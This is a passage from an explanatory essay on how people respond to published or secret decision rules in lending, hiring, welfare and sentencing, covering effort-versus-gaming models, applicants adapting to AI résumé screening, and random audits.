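The adjustments described so far have all been fake. But an applicant who learns that debt counts against her may pay some off, which actually makes her a safer borrower. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) examine when a rule can encourage that kind of effort instead of gaming.

Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Studying improves both marks. Students can also cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online, but each of these improves only one mark. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the final grade and an hour of study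 adds 2, so students do better by cheating. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so students do best by studying. Studying is also the best choice at any other weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

If cheating and copying get easier and each add 5 points an hour, a student who splits an hour between them gains 2.5 points on each mark. That is more than studying offers, so no choice of weights will encourage studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, no sensible rule can encourage the intended effort if people can swap it for some other effort that does better on what the evaluator measures. If they can't, a weighted sum is always enough. This helps anyone who wants to publish the rule, because a weighted sum is easy to read.

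A lender can apply this by choosing measures that are easier to improve honestly than to fake. An applicant can borrow money for a day to raise a bank balance, but raising the average balance over a year this way means borrowing the money for the whole year. The easiest way to get a record of paying on time is usually to pay on time. By contrast, Ghalme and colleagues describe people who hold several credit cards to improve their scores, which has nothing to do with whether they will repay.

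Designers who worry too much about gaming may base decisions on facts that nobody can change, because these are the hardest to fake. The old address in the mortgage case is one such fact. A rule based on former addresses would be almost impossible to game, but it would be useless to an applicant who wanted to become a better risk. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same point that rules people's behaviour can't affect remove the incentive to improve along with the gaming.

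People may also respond to a known rule in ways that hurt them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who studied a tool that assesses the risk to a family's children partly from the family's past use of public services, including food stamps. She argues that parents might avoid help they need for fear of a high score. Even if the agency hid the rule, a rumour that food stamps count could still deter parents, so the agency would have to stop counting them to prevent this.

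Publishing a list of criteria may not be enough to direct people's effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) analyzes cases where people don't fully know the rule or how one of their features affects another. An applicant may know that her credit history matters but not whether closing an old card would help or hurt it.

### Job applicants and AI screening

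Most employers don't publish how their software screens applications, but applicants still adapt to it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of those whose companies had a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants. And 88% agreed that qualified people get screened out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly.

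In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers said they dealt with such filters by running job descriptions through word cloud generators and adding the key terms to their résumés, or by asking a generative AI system what the screening software was likely to look for. The researchers call this using AI to outsmart AI screening, but it isn't always gaming. If a filter rejects a qualified bookkeeper because she wrote "ledgers" instead of "accounts", changing the word makes the filter's decision more accurate. An employer that published its key terms would let every applicant make the same correction, including those who hadn't thought of using a word cloud.

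A measure can lose its value even when nobody has published a rule, as happened with cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied an online platform that introduced an AI writing tool for people bidding on projects. Before the tool, a letter tailored to the job was a sign of an interested applicant. Afterwards, employers gave tailoring less weight when choosing whom to interview, especially if they had hired on the platform before the tool arrived. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* describes a model by Ashlagi and colleagues of what may happen next. In the model, the firm relies more on experience and rejects inexperienced people who would have been good at the job, but a fairly cheap extra assessment can give those people a chance again.

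Some weaknesses are unknown even to the employer. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) presents evidence that AI systems used in hiring favour their own writing, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality. An applicant who guessed which model an employer used could gain an advantage by choosing a writing assistant to match. No employer intended this preference, so it wouldn't appear in published criteria, and applicants could exploit it even if the criteria were secret. The employer has to find it by testing, for example by submitting versions of the same application rewritten by several models.

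### Where secrecy is defensible

Keeping a decision rule secret does the least harm when honest people wouldn't change their behaviour if they knew it. A passenger without a weapon doesn't need to know how a scanner recognises one, and if the scanner flags her bag by mistake, an officer can open it and correct the error within minutes. People carrying weapons would gain the most from knowing the details. Fraud detection is similar, since honest customers don't plan around it.

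The risk of gaming justifies hiding the method of detection, but not the grounds for a penalty. A blocked payment needs little explanation if the customer can release it with a phone call. The Uber drivers suspended after a system flagged them for fraud had lost their income, and they needed to know what they were accused of so they could respond.

Credit is different because honest applicants do plan around the lending rules, and a lender should welcome many of the changes they would make. In welfare benefits, the conditions for getting a payment have to be public, or people can't know what they are entitled to. An agency can still keep secret how it selects claims for a fraud check. The eligibility conditions and the selection method are easy to confuse when one system applies both.

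The case for secrecy is weakest in sentencing. Defendants can't change their age or erase a conviction to get a better score, so publishing a formula based on such facts creates little risk of gaming. Answers to a questionnaire, like the one behind Loomis's scores, are easier to fake. A court worried about this could verify the answers or leave them out, and the defendant could then see the whole formula. Governments also publish criminal penalties partly so that people will adjust their behavior to them.

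### Publishing part of the rule

A lender can disclose part of its decision rule by publishing its criteria and the direction in which each one counts, while withholding the exact weights. Applicants learn that lower debt and a larger deposit will help, but a cheat can't calculate the smallest lie that would work. The lender can still use the commitments described earlier to prove that it applied the same hidden weights to everyone.

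The drawback of withholding the weights is that honest applicants can't calculate how much to save either. Like the simulated borrowers, they may move in the right direction but stop short of the approval threshold. A lender that withholds its weights should therefore not also raise the threshold in anticipation of gaming. It could further reduce the uncertainty by publishing a level that guarantees approval. If enough applicants compare results, they may soon work out the weights anyway.

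Random audits allow the lender to publish everything. In the earlier example, go back to the public threshold of 70, and suppose that the lender closely checks one in ten of the applications it is about to approve. An applicant caught faking loses the loan and pays a penalty *F*. The person with most to gain is at 69 and needs one fake point, so the expected gain from faking is:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × *F* − 0.2 = 0.7 − 0.1*F*

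The expected gain from faking is negative if the penalty is more than seven times what the loan is worth to the applicant. If the lender checks one in five applicants, a penalty of more than three times that value is enough. Nobody then fakes, the lender selects the right applicants, and the people at 70 to 74 pay nothing. They can still foresee the decision. The only thing they can't foresee is whether the lender will check their payslips.

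An audit that mistakes an honest error for a lie would impose these severe penalties on somebody who did nothing wrong, so an accused applicant would need to see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. Audits also catch only false statements, and parents who buy an attic full of books to help their child's application can truthfully say they own them. A school that wants to stop that would have to measure something else, such as how well the child reads.
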